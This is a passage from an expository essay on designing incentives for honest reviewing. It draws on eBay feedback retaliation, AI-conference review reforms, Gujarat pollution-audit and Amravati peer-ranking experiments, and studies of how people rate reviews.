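Peer prediction gives no reward to the one expert who knows the directory-name trick, but the author of the file-path function can test that expert's claim and confirm it in a back-evaluation. The reviewed party has other advantages as a judge. In AIhub's *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Jaeho Kim argues that authors know their own work best and quickly spot a reviewer who hasn't engaged with it. Authors also read the whole critique anyway, including the comments that an agreement reward usually ignores, so rating it takes perhaps a minute, and an operator can collect ratings of every critique instead of checking a sample. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) also points to a lack of accountability, since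 a careless review that gets a good paper rejected hurts its authors but not the reviewer.

Even biased ratings can be informative when there are many of them. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model of buyers' learning to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions buyers could predict a seller's type with more than 95 per cent probability of being correct. But a conference referee may review only a few papers a year, and a reviewer who knows about the bias can exploit it.

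### When leniency pays

Suppose a reviewer has found a real fault. Reporting it lowers the back-evaluation by g points on average, compared with a lenient critique, and each point is worth b dollars to the reviewer. With probability p, the operator compares the critique with a trusted judgement and imposes a penalty of F dollars if the reviewer hid the fault. Leniency gains bg and costs pF on average, so a reviewer who cares only about money will be lenient whenever

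bg > pF.

If an honest, harsh critique lowers the reviewer's rating by 1.4 points and each point is worth $2, the reviewer gains $2.80 by being lenient. If the operator checks one critique in ten, the penalty for leniency must exceed $28 to make honesty the better choice. An operator may be unable to collect that much. If the reviewer earns $10 for the job and can lose no more than that, the operator must either check more than 28 per cent of critiques or reduce the value of a point to less than about 71 cents.

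The penalty, F, must be larger when the trusted judge makes mistakes. If the judge catches a hidden fault 80 per cent of the time but wrongly condemns an honest critique 10 per cent of the time, F must exceed $40. A smaller penalty is enough to deter a reviewer who dislikes lying. If the checks are perfect and the reviewer would give up $1 to avoid lying, the penalty need only be $18.

Reviewers can gain from being lenient even when most authors are fair. If 35 per cent of authors take four points off a reviewer's rating for a harsh critique and the rest take off nothing, the average loss, g, is still 1.4 points. Reviewers respond to the g they expect, so even false rumours of retaliation can soften critiques.

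Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this problem. If one honest reviewer finds serious faults in 60 per cent of works and another finds them in 20 per cent, then with g at 1.4 their average back-evaluations will differ by 0.56 points however many works they review. The operator could compare each rating only with ratings of critiques that reached the same verdict. If failing verdicts usually get 2.6 out of 5, a reviewer who gets 3 for one is doing well. This removes the average reward for leniency, although an author whose bad work unexpectedly passes may be grateful enough to give a higher rating than most.

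### Four motives that produce the same pattern

Suppose a reviewer fails the file-path function and its author rates the review 2 out of 5. The author may be retaliating, or may sincerely believe that nobody would create a directory with such a name. A second reviewer passes the code with warm praise and gets a 5 from an author who is returning the favour. A third notices the flaw that the second missed, but passes the code for fear of a low rating. An analyst who has only the verdicts and ratings sees only that harsh critiques earn low ratings and mild ones earn high ratings.

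These motives call for different remedies. If authors have to rate a review before they learn its verdict, they can't use the rating to punish it. That will reassure reviewers who fear this punishment only if they trust the arrangement. When an author sincerely thinks a criticism is wrong, someone else has to decide who is right, and it may be the author. An operator who discarded every low rating that followed a harsh verdict would therefore protect careless reviewers as well as honest ones.

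Knowing who rated first helps to separate the motives. On eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale, and for years the site published each rating immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (*Engineering Trust*, 2012) studied about 458,000 sales in which both sides left a rating. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A sale that disappointed both sides would produce some correlation in either order, but the large gap suggests that many sellers were responding to the rating they had just received.

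Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, went further with 51,062 auctions of rare coins. They used the order and timing of ratings to estimate how satisfied traders really were, and how one side's rating changed the other's willingness to report:

- Retaliation: after a negative rating from the buyer, sellers who had had a bad experience themselves reported it at about five times the usual rate.
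- Fear: once the seller had posted a positive rating and could not post another, buyers with a bad experience reported it at about two and a half times the usual rate.
- Returned favours: a positive rating from the seller cut buyers' reports of mediocre outcomes to about a third of the usual rate. A positive rating from the buyer cut sellers' reports of bad outcomes to a quarter.

The method assumes that traders may keep quiet but don't lie. It would count a satisfied seller who posted a negative rating in retaliation as dissatisfied, so it can't fully separate retaliation from sincere complaints.

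### Silence, order and visibility

Dellarocas and Wood estimate that 78.9 per cent of buyers were satisfied, 20.4 per cent mildly dissatisfied and 0.7 per cent very dissatisfied. When the seller hadn't yet posted a rating, satisfied buyers reported their experience 67.7 per cent of the time, mildly dissatisfied buyers 2.6 per cent, and very dissatisfied buyers about 79 per cent, though that last estimate is imprecise. At these rates, 98 per cent of the reports would be favourable. Of the buyers who stayed silent, 44 per cent would have been mildly dissatisfied, more than double the share among all buyers.

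Dellarocas and Wood therefore argue that eBay should publish how many transactions received no rating. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2008) suggested that insurers could use the same reasoning to interpret missing reviews from patients who fear that a physician will sue them over a bad one.

A referee who has accepted an assignment must write something but can leave out a fault. Authors can also withhold their opinion, by not rating the review. If ratings are optional and mildly disappointed authors don't bother to give one, the average rating will make mediocre reviewers look better than they are. The operator can prevent this by requiring a rating, or at least reveal it by reporting how many authors gave none.

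Whether a threat of retaliation is believable depends on the rules. A purely selfish seller would gain nothing by retaliating if they would never meet the buyer again and nobody else could see the ratings they gave. Bolton and colleagues suggest why eBay sellers retaliated. Some were probably angry. Retaliation was also visible in a seller's history, where it could warn future buyers not to complain. And because eBay let the two sides agree to withdraw their ratings, a seller could give a negative rating and then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. An operator can hide past ratings and forbid such withdrawals, but in a small research field the same people may review each other for years, so they can still build a reputation for retaliating, or exchange favours.

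Bolton and colleagues compared two changes to eBay's rules. One was blind feedback, in which neither side could see the other's rating in time to respond to it. The other let buyers add ratings of the seller that the seller couldn't answer. Blind feedback prevents retaliation within a single exchange, but it also prevents traders from rewarding a good rating with one of their own. On eBay, both sides left ratings in about 64 per cent of sales, compared with an expected 49 per cent if each side had decided independently. If traders who hoped for a good rating in return stopped rating, a larger share of the remaining ratings would come from people with complaints. Airbnb later tested simultaneous disclosure, a form of blind feedback, in a randomized trial.

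Anonymity protects reviewers from retaliation outside the scheme, such as a hostile review of their own next paper, but not from a low rating from the author. The operator adds that rating to the reviewer's record even if the author never learns who the reviewer is. Anonymity can also fail, as it did when a leak exposed reviewers' identities at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference.

Blind feedback is harder to arrange for critiques than for sales. A buyer and a seller can each rate a transaction without seeing the other's rating, but an author has to read at least part of a critique before rating it.

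### Rating a review before seeing its criticisms

Most AI conferences release a review to authors all at once. Kim and colleagues propose splitting it into two parts. Authors would first see the reviewer's summary of the paper, the strengths, and the clarifying questions. They would then rate how well the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the questions were constructive and showed careful reading. They would see the weaknesses and overall scores only after these ratings were final. The usual discussion with reviewers would follow.

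Authors would also receive reviews written by a language model, labelled as such and hidden from the human reviewers. Authors could compare these with the other reviews and flag any that seemed to have been written by a model. This might deter reviewers from submitting a model's work as their own.

The researchers chose this order because authors tend to rate favourable reviews as more helpful. Meta-reviewers, who make the final decisions on papers, would see the authors' rating and the reviewer's average across several papers. Reviewers with high ratings could earn "top 10%" or "top 30%" badges for their academic profiles, while repeated low ratings or flags could lead to restrictions on reviewing and submitting. The safeguards include limiting the length of the first part and requiring authors to justify their flags. A conference could also exempt reviewers from author ratings if several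 of them gave a paper low scores.

In the leniency model, this design is meant to reduce g to zero, since authors can't mark a reviewer down for criticisms they haven't read. It works only if the first part doesn't reveal the verdict, and a thin list of strengths or a pointed question may be enough to reveal it. If such hints restore half of the original drop in ratings, g is 0.7 and the necessary penalty is $14 instead of $28. Reviewers could also hide a harsh verdict behind exaggerated praise. Kim told AIhub that the potential for gaming through overly positive reviews was strong, and that he and his colleagues were still looking for remedies. The exemption doesn't help a reviewer who alone finds a serious fault, since the other scores will be high.

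The ratings also can't measure everything the badges are supposed to reward. Kim and colleagues want badges to go to reviewers who identify crucial issues, but authors rate reviews before they see which issues the reviewers raised. A reviewer who writes a competent summary and then makes baseless criticisms would score as well as one whose criticisms are sound. Someone else, such as the meta-reviewer, would have to tell them apart.

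Kim and colleagues also propose an impact score based on how often the papers someone reviewed are later cited. It would work like the h-index, so a reviewer would score 10 after reviewing ten papers with at least ten citations each. They hope this will encourage reviewers to identify good research. However, it would give a reviewer credit for a highly cited paper regardless of how useful the review was, and no credit for exposing a fatal error that kept a paper from being published.

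### Points, complaints and votes

Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, objects that much of a review's quality depends on whether its criticisms are sound and well supported. Ratings from authors who haven't seen the criticisms would be noisy and encourage vague summaries and inflated praise. Poor negative reviews, which are probably most authors' main complaint, would go unpunished. This objection is largely right, but a reviewer who hasn't read the paper will often reveal it in the summary or the questions, so the two-stage scheme can still catch low effort even though it misses unfounded criticism.

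Zhong also expects badges to have little influence and proposes a currency that researchers could spend at several conferences. It would be called OpenReview Points, after the platform that many AI conferences use to manage reviews. The suggested prices are only illustrative:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Complete a standard review | earn 1 |
| Complete an emergency review | earn 2 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | earn 3 more |
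| Opt out of an assigned review | pay 5 |
| Exempt a co-author from reviewing | pay 10 |
| Request an extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper | pay 50, which the new reviewer earns |
| Get free conference registration | pay 100 |

Authors might also deposit 10 points with each submission and lose them if the paper was neither accepted nor a fair attempt. Nobody could buy points or give them away. To limit abuse, conferences could restrict certain actions to lead authors, cap how often each person takes those actions, and require more points for repeated use.

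Fellow reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, could also vote to add or deduct points. An author could report a bad review, but the reviewer would be penalized only if nearly all the paper's other reviewers agreed and the area chair confirmed the penalty. The reviewer could then appeal. Authors could thus respond to the criticisms but could not punish a reviewer on their own.

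This protects an honest critic much better if the voters make mistakes independently. Suppose an author complains unfairly about a harsh review, and two other reviewers and the area chair each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly agreeing. The complaint succeeds only if all three agree. If their mistakes are independent, that happens 0.8 per cent of the time, and with a five-point penalty the critic loses 0.04 points on average. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they like the paper for the same reason, it happens 20 per cent of the time, and the critic loses one point on average, as much as the critic earned for the review.

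Shared mistakes are especially likely when one reviewer has noticed something the others missed. If two reviewers passed the file-path function, they will help decide whether to penalize the expert who failed it. An expert who expects this has a reason to conform, just as they would if reviewers were rewarded for agreeing. An objection that takes an afternoon to verify is riskier to raise than one the others can test quickly.

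The scheme is also weak against leniency, because authors have no reason to report a flattering review. Zhong suggests awarding points to reviewers who give detailed feedback on each other's reviews. But these reviewers would have to read the paper closely themselves to notice an omission. The deposit could also give authors more reason to retaliate. Conferences would identify poor submissions partly by uniformly low ratings, so an author could lose points as well as a publication after a harsh review.

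Zhong, who offers no experimental data, recommends that conferences start by using points to allocate perks they already offer, such as free registration, so they can compare the results with earlier years. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest trying their scheme first in workshops or small conference tracks.

### When the target benefits from a critique

Many economic models of academic publishing leave out a referee's personal stake in the verdict. Popov (2025), in *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing*, observes that referees in these models often simply report an honest impression to the editor. Real referees sometimes judge papers that criticize their own ideas. Bright (2026), in *A brief observation on the relationship between antecedent status and reviewing incentives*, argues that academics' incentives to gain credit should typically make these referees particularly generous,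 though people commonly expect them to be especially harsh.

Citations are one plausible incentive of this kind. A published critique cites the work it attacks and suggests that the work is worth arguing about, so a referee who blocks a critique of their own work gives up both the citation and the attention. Barnett analysed more than 37,000 reviews in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* and found that the odds of approval were 1.61 times as high when the article cited the reviewer's work. This fits Bright's argument but doesn't test it directly, because most citations aren't critiques.

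If Bright is right, g could be small or even negative for public critiques of established work, and reviewers would gain little from softening them. Authors awaiting a conference decision are in a different position because a harsh review makes their paper less likely to appear and, if confidential, brings them no attention. Scholars who benefit from any published response also have little reason to reject a weak one, so their approval is poor evidence that the critique is correct.

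## Experiments that paid human reviewers for accuracy

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had much more influence over their auditors than conference authors have over the referees they rate, because each plant chose and paid the firm that audited its pollution. An auditor who reported high readings could lose the client, and a reputation for leniency could attract others. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these incentives for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements and examined whether the plants' pollution changed.

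### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a scheme set up by the Gujarat High Court has required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler's exhaust, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

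The regulator nevertheless thought the reports were too unreliable to act on. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A comparison group of 240 plants went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

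- Choice of auditor: the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- Source of pay: a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Spot checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year only, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

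In the leniency model, the first two changes removed most of what an auditor could gain by being lenient. The spot checks made it more likely that someone would notice a false report, and accuracy pay set a definite penalty for filing one.

To calculate the accuracy payment, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. This put different pollutants on one scale. They averaged the results for water and for air separately, then took the mean of the two. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

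Pollution varies from day to day, and the typical repeat visit came ten days after the audit, so even an honest auditor would rarely match its readings exactly. Paying auditors by rank allows for this because they all face similar noise. But in the formula the researchers describe, overstating one pollutant cancels out understating another, so an auditor could score well with two wrong readings. This matters less when most errors run in the same direction, as they tended to in Gujarat.

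### How the false reports came to light

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of comparison plants, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. The clearest results are for suspended particles in boiler exhaust, for which the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of comparison plants met the limit, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, only 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit.

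The auditors seem to have made up readings just below the legal limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Honest readings could also cluster there if plants reduced their pollution just enough to comply, or if a sympathetic regulator set the limit at a level most plants already met. But the repeat readings would then have clustered there too, and they didn't.

Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of the repeat readings at comparison plants were within the limit, but auditors falsely reported compliance for another 29 per cent. The new arrangements cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors still adjusted their figures slightly. In the treatment group, 39 per cent of the particle readings that auditors reported were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

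The same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the result isn't explained by the more honest firms volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings from plants in the treatment group were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

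The treatment plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants, and most of the difference was in water pollution. Part of the overall difference came from a few very high readings at comparison plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

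The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Honest critiques thus changed behaviour mainly at the plants where the regulator was most likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in under 10 per cent when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit.

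### What accuracy pay added

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from paying for accuracy, because every plant in the treatment group received all the changes at once. Auditors may have reported more truthfully because the plant could no longer fire them, because the fee now covered the work, or because they expected a check. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably do little alone. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but never checked could still invent readings as before.

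Accuracy pay began only in the second year. During the first year, the pollution levels that auditors reported for treatment plants fell from season to season, probably because the plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began, the reported levels jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the payment had an effect of its own. But they did not randomize its timing, so anything else that changed for treatment plants at the start of that year, such as the new allocation of auditors, could also explain the jump.

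Auditors reported much higher readings at treatment plants from the start of the first year, when they all earned the same fee regardless of accuracy. Independence, adequate pay and random checks therefore seem to have improved reporting a good deal without any formula tying pay to accuracy. Even then, auditors may have expected to lose their place in the scheme if their results were poor. Tentative evidence also suggests that checks by themselves improve accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a surprise repeat visit at a comparison plant became more accurate at comparison plants.

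The researchers estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

### Neighbours who rank each other

For their main question in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked small-business owners' neighbours which owners in a group would gain most from a cash grant. They could not check the answers as Duflo and colleagues could check an auditor's reading, by taking another sample. In Amravati, also in India, they placed 1,345 entrepreneurs in 274 groups of about five people who lived near each other. Members ranked themselves and the rest of their group, and about a third of the entrepreneurs, chosen by lottery,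 then received $100.

The neighbours were good at identifying which entrepreneurs would benefit most from a grant. Grants raised monthly profits by an average of 9.4 per cent of the grant's value, but by 24 to 30 per cent for entrepreneurs whom their group had ranked in the top third. The researchers wanted to know whether people would still share this knowledge honestly if their answers affected who got the money.

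The researchers told half the groups that the rankings were only for research. They told the other half that whoever their group ranked highest on certain questions would receive extra lottery tickets, and so a better chance of winning a grant. Each first place actually earned one extra ticket, on top of the 20 that everyone had. The researchers also randomly varied whether they paid groups for truthful answers and whether members could see each other's rankings afterwards.

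The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the rankings with what each entrepreneur had reported about their own income, assets and expected profits in a survey done before anyone knew about the ranking exercise. Surveyors confirmed that households owned the assets they listed, but the other answers were only self-reported. All groups ranked who would gain most from a grant before they heard that any ranking could affect the lottery. The experiment therefore shows how much people distorted their rankings of income, assets and profits, but not whether they would distort their forecasts of who would gain most from a grant, which a lender would most want to use.

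In Hussam, Rigol and Roth's 2020 working paper, the correlation between rankings and true outcomes was 24 to 35 per cent lower when grants were at stake. *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary of the paper's later version by the research centre J-PAL, gives the drop as 30 to 34 per cent. People ranked their relatives and close friends too high.

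The payments followed a peer-prediction rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which adapts Prelec's method to small groups. As in Prelec's method, each member gave an answer (where a neighbour ranked) and predicted the others' answers, and part of the payment rewarded accurate predictions. The rule calculated the other part by taking another member's prediction for a given rank, raising it if the first member had given the neighbour that rank and lowering it otherwise, then scoring the result against a third member's answer. Honest answers earn more for the same reason as under Prelec's method.

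Members who answered truthfully could expect to earn about 100 rupees extra, roughly two-thirds of an average day's wage. The payments doubled how accurately people ranked their neighbours and made them less likely to favour family and friends, but did little to improve how accurately they ranked themselves. According to J-PAL, payments at least doubled accuracy whether or not grants were at stake. If so, paid groups with grants at stake should have been at least as accurate as unpaid groups with no grants at stake.

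Letting members see each other's rankings also doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, but had little effect when grants were at stake. People can be ashamed to lie in front of others, but relatives who see the rankings may also expect a high one. Hussam and colleagues caution that the estimate may be noisy.

The groups with incentive pay also had to predict each other's answers, while the groups paid a fixed sum made no predictions. Any difference between them may therefore not be due to the incentive alone, because thinking about what others would say might improve a ranking even without money. An experiment by Shaw and colleagues, described by Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013) in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, gives some reason to suspect this. People analysing the content of a text or website were more accurate under schemes that combined a financial reward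 with a request to think about how their peers would respond.

Masetto and Ubfal (2023) reproduced the main findings in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* but found a coding error. After the correction, ordinary facts about entrepreneurs and their households predicted returns better than the neighbours' rankings did, although the two together predicted them best. The error didn't affect the results on stakes and payments.

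### When players learn to agree

Peer-prediction payments did harm in an online game run by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (*Trick or Treat*, 2014). Players recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, received private information and reported it. They repeated the game many times. In one treatment, their pay depended on how their reports compared with other players' reports. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), which reviews such experiments, the researchers explained the general idea and showed the possible earnings but left out the mathematics.

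*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) found that players paid for agreeing with each other soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. Players who received fixed pay told the truth more often. This is direct evidence that real people can settle on the uninformative equilibria in peer prediction theory.

The game differed from the Amravati experiment in ways that probably matter. Players with fixed pay had nothing to gain by lying, so a reward had little dishonesty to correct. The Amravati entrepreneurs had a reason to lie if it could help a relative win a grant. The players could also watch their earnings over many rounds and learn which reports paid best, whereas the entrepreneurs answered each question once, behind a screen. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters disagree about how often such coordination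 is a problem in practice, but they find the evidence from *Trick or Treat* compelling.

Carvalho and colleagues had better results with a reviewing task. Reviewers whose reward depended on pairwise agreement wrote more accurate reviews than those who, as in ordinary peer review, had no direct incentive to be honest. The scheme extends the earlier one by Carvalho and Larson, and its proof no longer requires reviewers to think every grade equally likely beforehand. Like most such proofs, it still assumes that reviewers share the same beliefs and don't communicate with each other.

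In the same experiment, Carvalho and colleagues combined the reviews by giving more weight to opinions that were close to each other. The combined review was consistently more accurate than a simple average. This weighting makes sense if outlying reviews are mostly careless, but it would also reduce the influence of a lone expert.

Telling reviewers about their errors can make them more accurate even without payment. In *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013) told students in a large online course whether they had been grading too high or too low, and their later grades were more accurate. Such feedback suits reviewers who are unintentionally strict or generous, but it would do little to stop an entrepreneur in Amravati from deliberately ranking a cousin first.

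Payment cannot elicit knowledge that reviewers don't have. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a randomized trial from 2020 in which online workers made long-term forecasts under several reward schemes, including one that combined a proper scoring rule with the correlated agreement rule. In every group, the average error was larger than random guessing would have produced. The trial gives little evidence about which reward scheme is best, because none of the groups seems to have had useful information to report.

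### Paying people who judge AI outputs

None of these experiments tested people who label or compare AI outputs, but the Gujarat method transfers fairly easily. A firm that hires people to judge AI answers can have an expert repeat a random sample of their judgements. It can also mix in tasks whose correct answers it already has, and pay a bonus to those who get them right.

Known-answer items are cheap to reuse, and a firm can create them by planting faults. McAleese and colleagues, for example, had contractors insert bugs into AI-written code, so they knew of at least one problem that a good critique should mention. A rater who approves such code has missed a bug, even if the other raters approve it too.

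Using more hidden items with known answers makes a bonus much better at distinguishing careful raters from guessers. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers and earn a bonus for getting at least four of five hidden items right. A rater who guesses will earn it about 19 per cent of the time, and a careful rater who is right 90 per cent of the time will miss it about 8 per cent of the time. If the bonus requires 16 correct answers out of 20, the guesser earns it only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the careful rater misses it about 4 per cent of the time.

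Known-answer items have drawbacks that repeated pollution readings don't. Planted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones, and raters who recognize them can work hard on those items and skim the rest. The Gujarat auditors couldn't do this because the colleges' choice of which readings to repeat didn't depend on anything the auditor could see. An answer key, like any other reference judgement, can also be incomplete.

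When raters judge which of two answers is more helpful, there may be no correct answer to score them against. The firm then has to score them against its own staff's preference, so the bonus pays raters to predict that preference, as in Prendergast's model of yes men. Accuracy bonuses are easier to justify for questions with checkable answers, such as whether a program runs or a quotation is genuine.

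### Independent references and payments people understand

Auditors in Gujarat could not change the reference, because it came from engineers whom the plants neither chose nor paid. *Trick or Treat* used other players' reports as the reference, so the group as a whole could change it by reporting differently.

But the reference doesn't have to come from an expert. In a 2013 experiment by Huang and Fu, which Carvalho and colleagues also describe, people who were told that their reward depended on how similar their answers were to other people's gave more accurate answers than those told that it depended on similarity to a trusted answer. A peer's honest answer can serve as an independent reference if people can't coordinate, and they may find it easier to imagine than an expert's. Whether reviewers can influence the reference therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from an expert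 or a peer.

Reviewers also have to know what the payment rewards, and explaining the formula doesn't always make this clear. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, studied a version of the quadratic rule in which the score sets a person's chance of winning a fixed prize. This is meant to keep people honest even if they dislike risk. Participants knew the true probability they were supposed to report, so the researchers could tell when a report was false. More than 40 per cent of reports were false when the researchers gave participants full information about the incentives, and participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the figures for those incentives.

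A small mistake barely lowers the chance of winning under this rule, which may be part of the problem. If the true probability is 20 per cent, an honest report gives an 84 per cent chance of winning, and a report of 30 per cent gives 83 per cent. A participant who slightly misunderstands the formula therefore has little reason to notice the mistake.

The field experiments dealt with the difficulty in different ways. In Gujarat, the researchers applied the accuracy formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked before any money depended on it. In Amravati, many participants weren't comfortable with numbers, so surveyors didn't explain the formula and told them only that truthful people would earn more.

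Roth and Rigol (2016), in *Paying for the Truth*, had tested this approach with a similar population. In some groups, surveyors fully explained a simple payment based on a later measure of accuracy. In others, they used peer prediction and just assured people that honesty paid best. Both improved accuracy by about the same amount over no payment. Roth and Rigol also used people's stated beliefs about each other's answers to estimate what each person could expect to earn, and found that honesty did maximize expected earnings under the rule later used in Amravati.

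That finding matters because an assurance works only as long as people believe it. The players in *Trick or Treat* could see their possible earnings and discovered that telling the truth didn't pay the most. Auditors and annotators who do the same job every month will have plenty of time to discover the same thing if it is true of their pay.

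## Experiments on ratings given by the people reviewed

The schemes in Gujarat and Amravati compared each critique with a repeat measurement or with other people's answers. A back-evaluation requires only a rating from the person who received the critique, who has probably read it closely. Patchan and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in their study of undergraduates.

### Two reviewing grades in one physics course

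The students were taking an introductory laboratory course. Each wrote one formal report and then reviewed four classmates' drafts on a website, rating every draft on ten aspects and commenting under six headings. Reviewing counted for 3 per cent of the course grade, and the researchers randomly assigned whole class sections to one of three ways of calculating the reviewing grade. In some sections it depended on consistency, the correlation between a student's 40 ratings and the average ratings other reviewers gave the same drafts. In others it depended on how the writers of the drafts rated the student's comments, and in the rest it depended on both.

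Each grade might improve only what it measures, but Patchan and colleagues also considered that grading comments might improve ratings, even for students who earn nothing for consistency. Reviewers can rate a draft on a general impression, but to write a useful comment, they have to read closely enough to find a problem, explain it and think of a repair.

The main results favour this idea. Students who believed that helpfulness counted wrote more criticism, and their ratings were more consistent than those of students who believed that only consistency counted. But the researchers had grouped students by belief because most had misunderstood their grading rule. The averages look different when students are grouped by the rule that really applied to them:

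| Average per student | Believed both counted | Believed only consistency counted | Believed only helpfulness counted | Assigned to both | Assigned to consistency | Assigned to helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of ratings | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Words of comment | 1,288 | 887 | 1,336 | 1,247 | 1,072 | 1,405 |
| Comments of 50 words or more | 6.8 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
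| Criticisms | 25.5 | 21.4 | 27.9 | 26.1 | 24.3 | 26.7 |
| Comments that locate the problem | 16.6 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 18.2 |

Patchan and colleagues describe the results by assignment and by belief as similar, with weaker effects by assignment. That is fair for the comments but not for the ratings. Students whose grade actually depended on helpfulness alone gave slightly less consistent ratings than the others, so only the grouping by belief supports the claim that a helpfulness grade improves ratings.

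The evidence from that grouping is weak. Only 28 of the 195 students in the main analysis believed that consistency alone counted. The instructor had told everyone repeatedly that the point of reviewing was to help authors, so these students may have been paying less attention to the course. The researchers also left out 49 students who thought that neither consistency nor helpfulness counted. If expecting a helpfulness grade had made students work harder, these 49 should have done less than those who expected one, but in general they did not differ significantly from the other groups.

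The evidence for an effect on comments is stronger. Students assigned to the helpfulness grade wrote 31 per cent more words than those assigned to the consistency grade, nearly twice as many long comments, and a third more comments that located the problem. They made only 10 per cent more criticisms. The researchers report only averages for this comparison, and they assigned whole class sections rather than individual students to each grade, so some of the difference could be due to chance or to good teaching in particular sections.

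Higher consistency wouldn't have shown that the ratings were more accurate. If every reviewer of a lab report overlooks the same mistake in the data analysis, their ratings can still agree perfectly. A correlation also ignores how strict a reviewer is, so giving every draft exactly one point too many doesn't lower it. Teaching assistants graded the final reports on the same scale, but students had revised the reports by then, and Patchan and colleagues didn't use those grades.

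The authors gave all the groups about the same helpfulness ratings, averaging 4.4 out of 5, and most ratings were a 4 or a 5, so the students who wrote more earned almost nothing for it. They may have worked harder because they expected authors to notice, and students who reviewed every month might learn not to expect this. There was little sign that the prospect of a rating made reviewers lenient. Average scores for the drafts did not differ significantly between the groups, and students who thought only helpfulness counted made the most criticisms.

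### Padding a review

The clearest gain in the physics course was in how much students wrote, so it matters whether people who rate reviews can tell length from quality. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They took one review of each of ten papers and made a longer version that added nothing useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, wrote out multiple-choice answers in words, and added sentences announcing what the reviewer was about to discuss. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

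The researchers then randomly gave each of 458 people one of the two versions. These evaluators had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference. They could read the paper but had not seen its real reviews, and nobody told them the study was about length. They scored the original reviews 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29, on a scale from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("exceptional").

Evaluators also rated each review on four criteria, using a five-point scale. Padding had the largest effect on ratings for coverage, which rose by 0.83 points although the padded reviews covered no more of the paper. Evaluators also thought the padded reviews showed a slightly better understanding of the paper. Padding raised the overall score by 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but only 124 meta-reviewers took part, so the difference may be due to chance.

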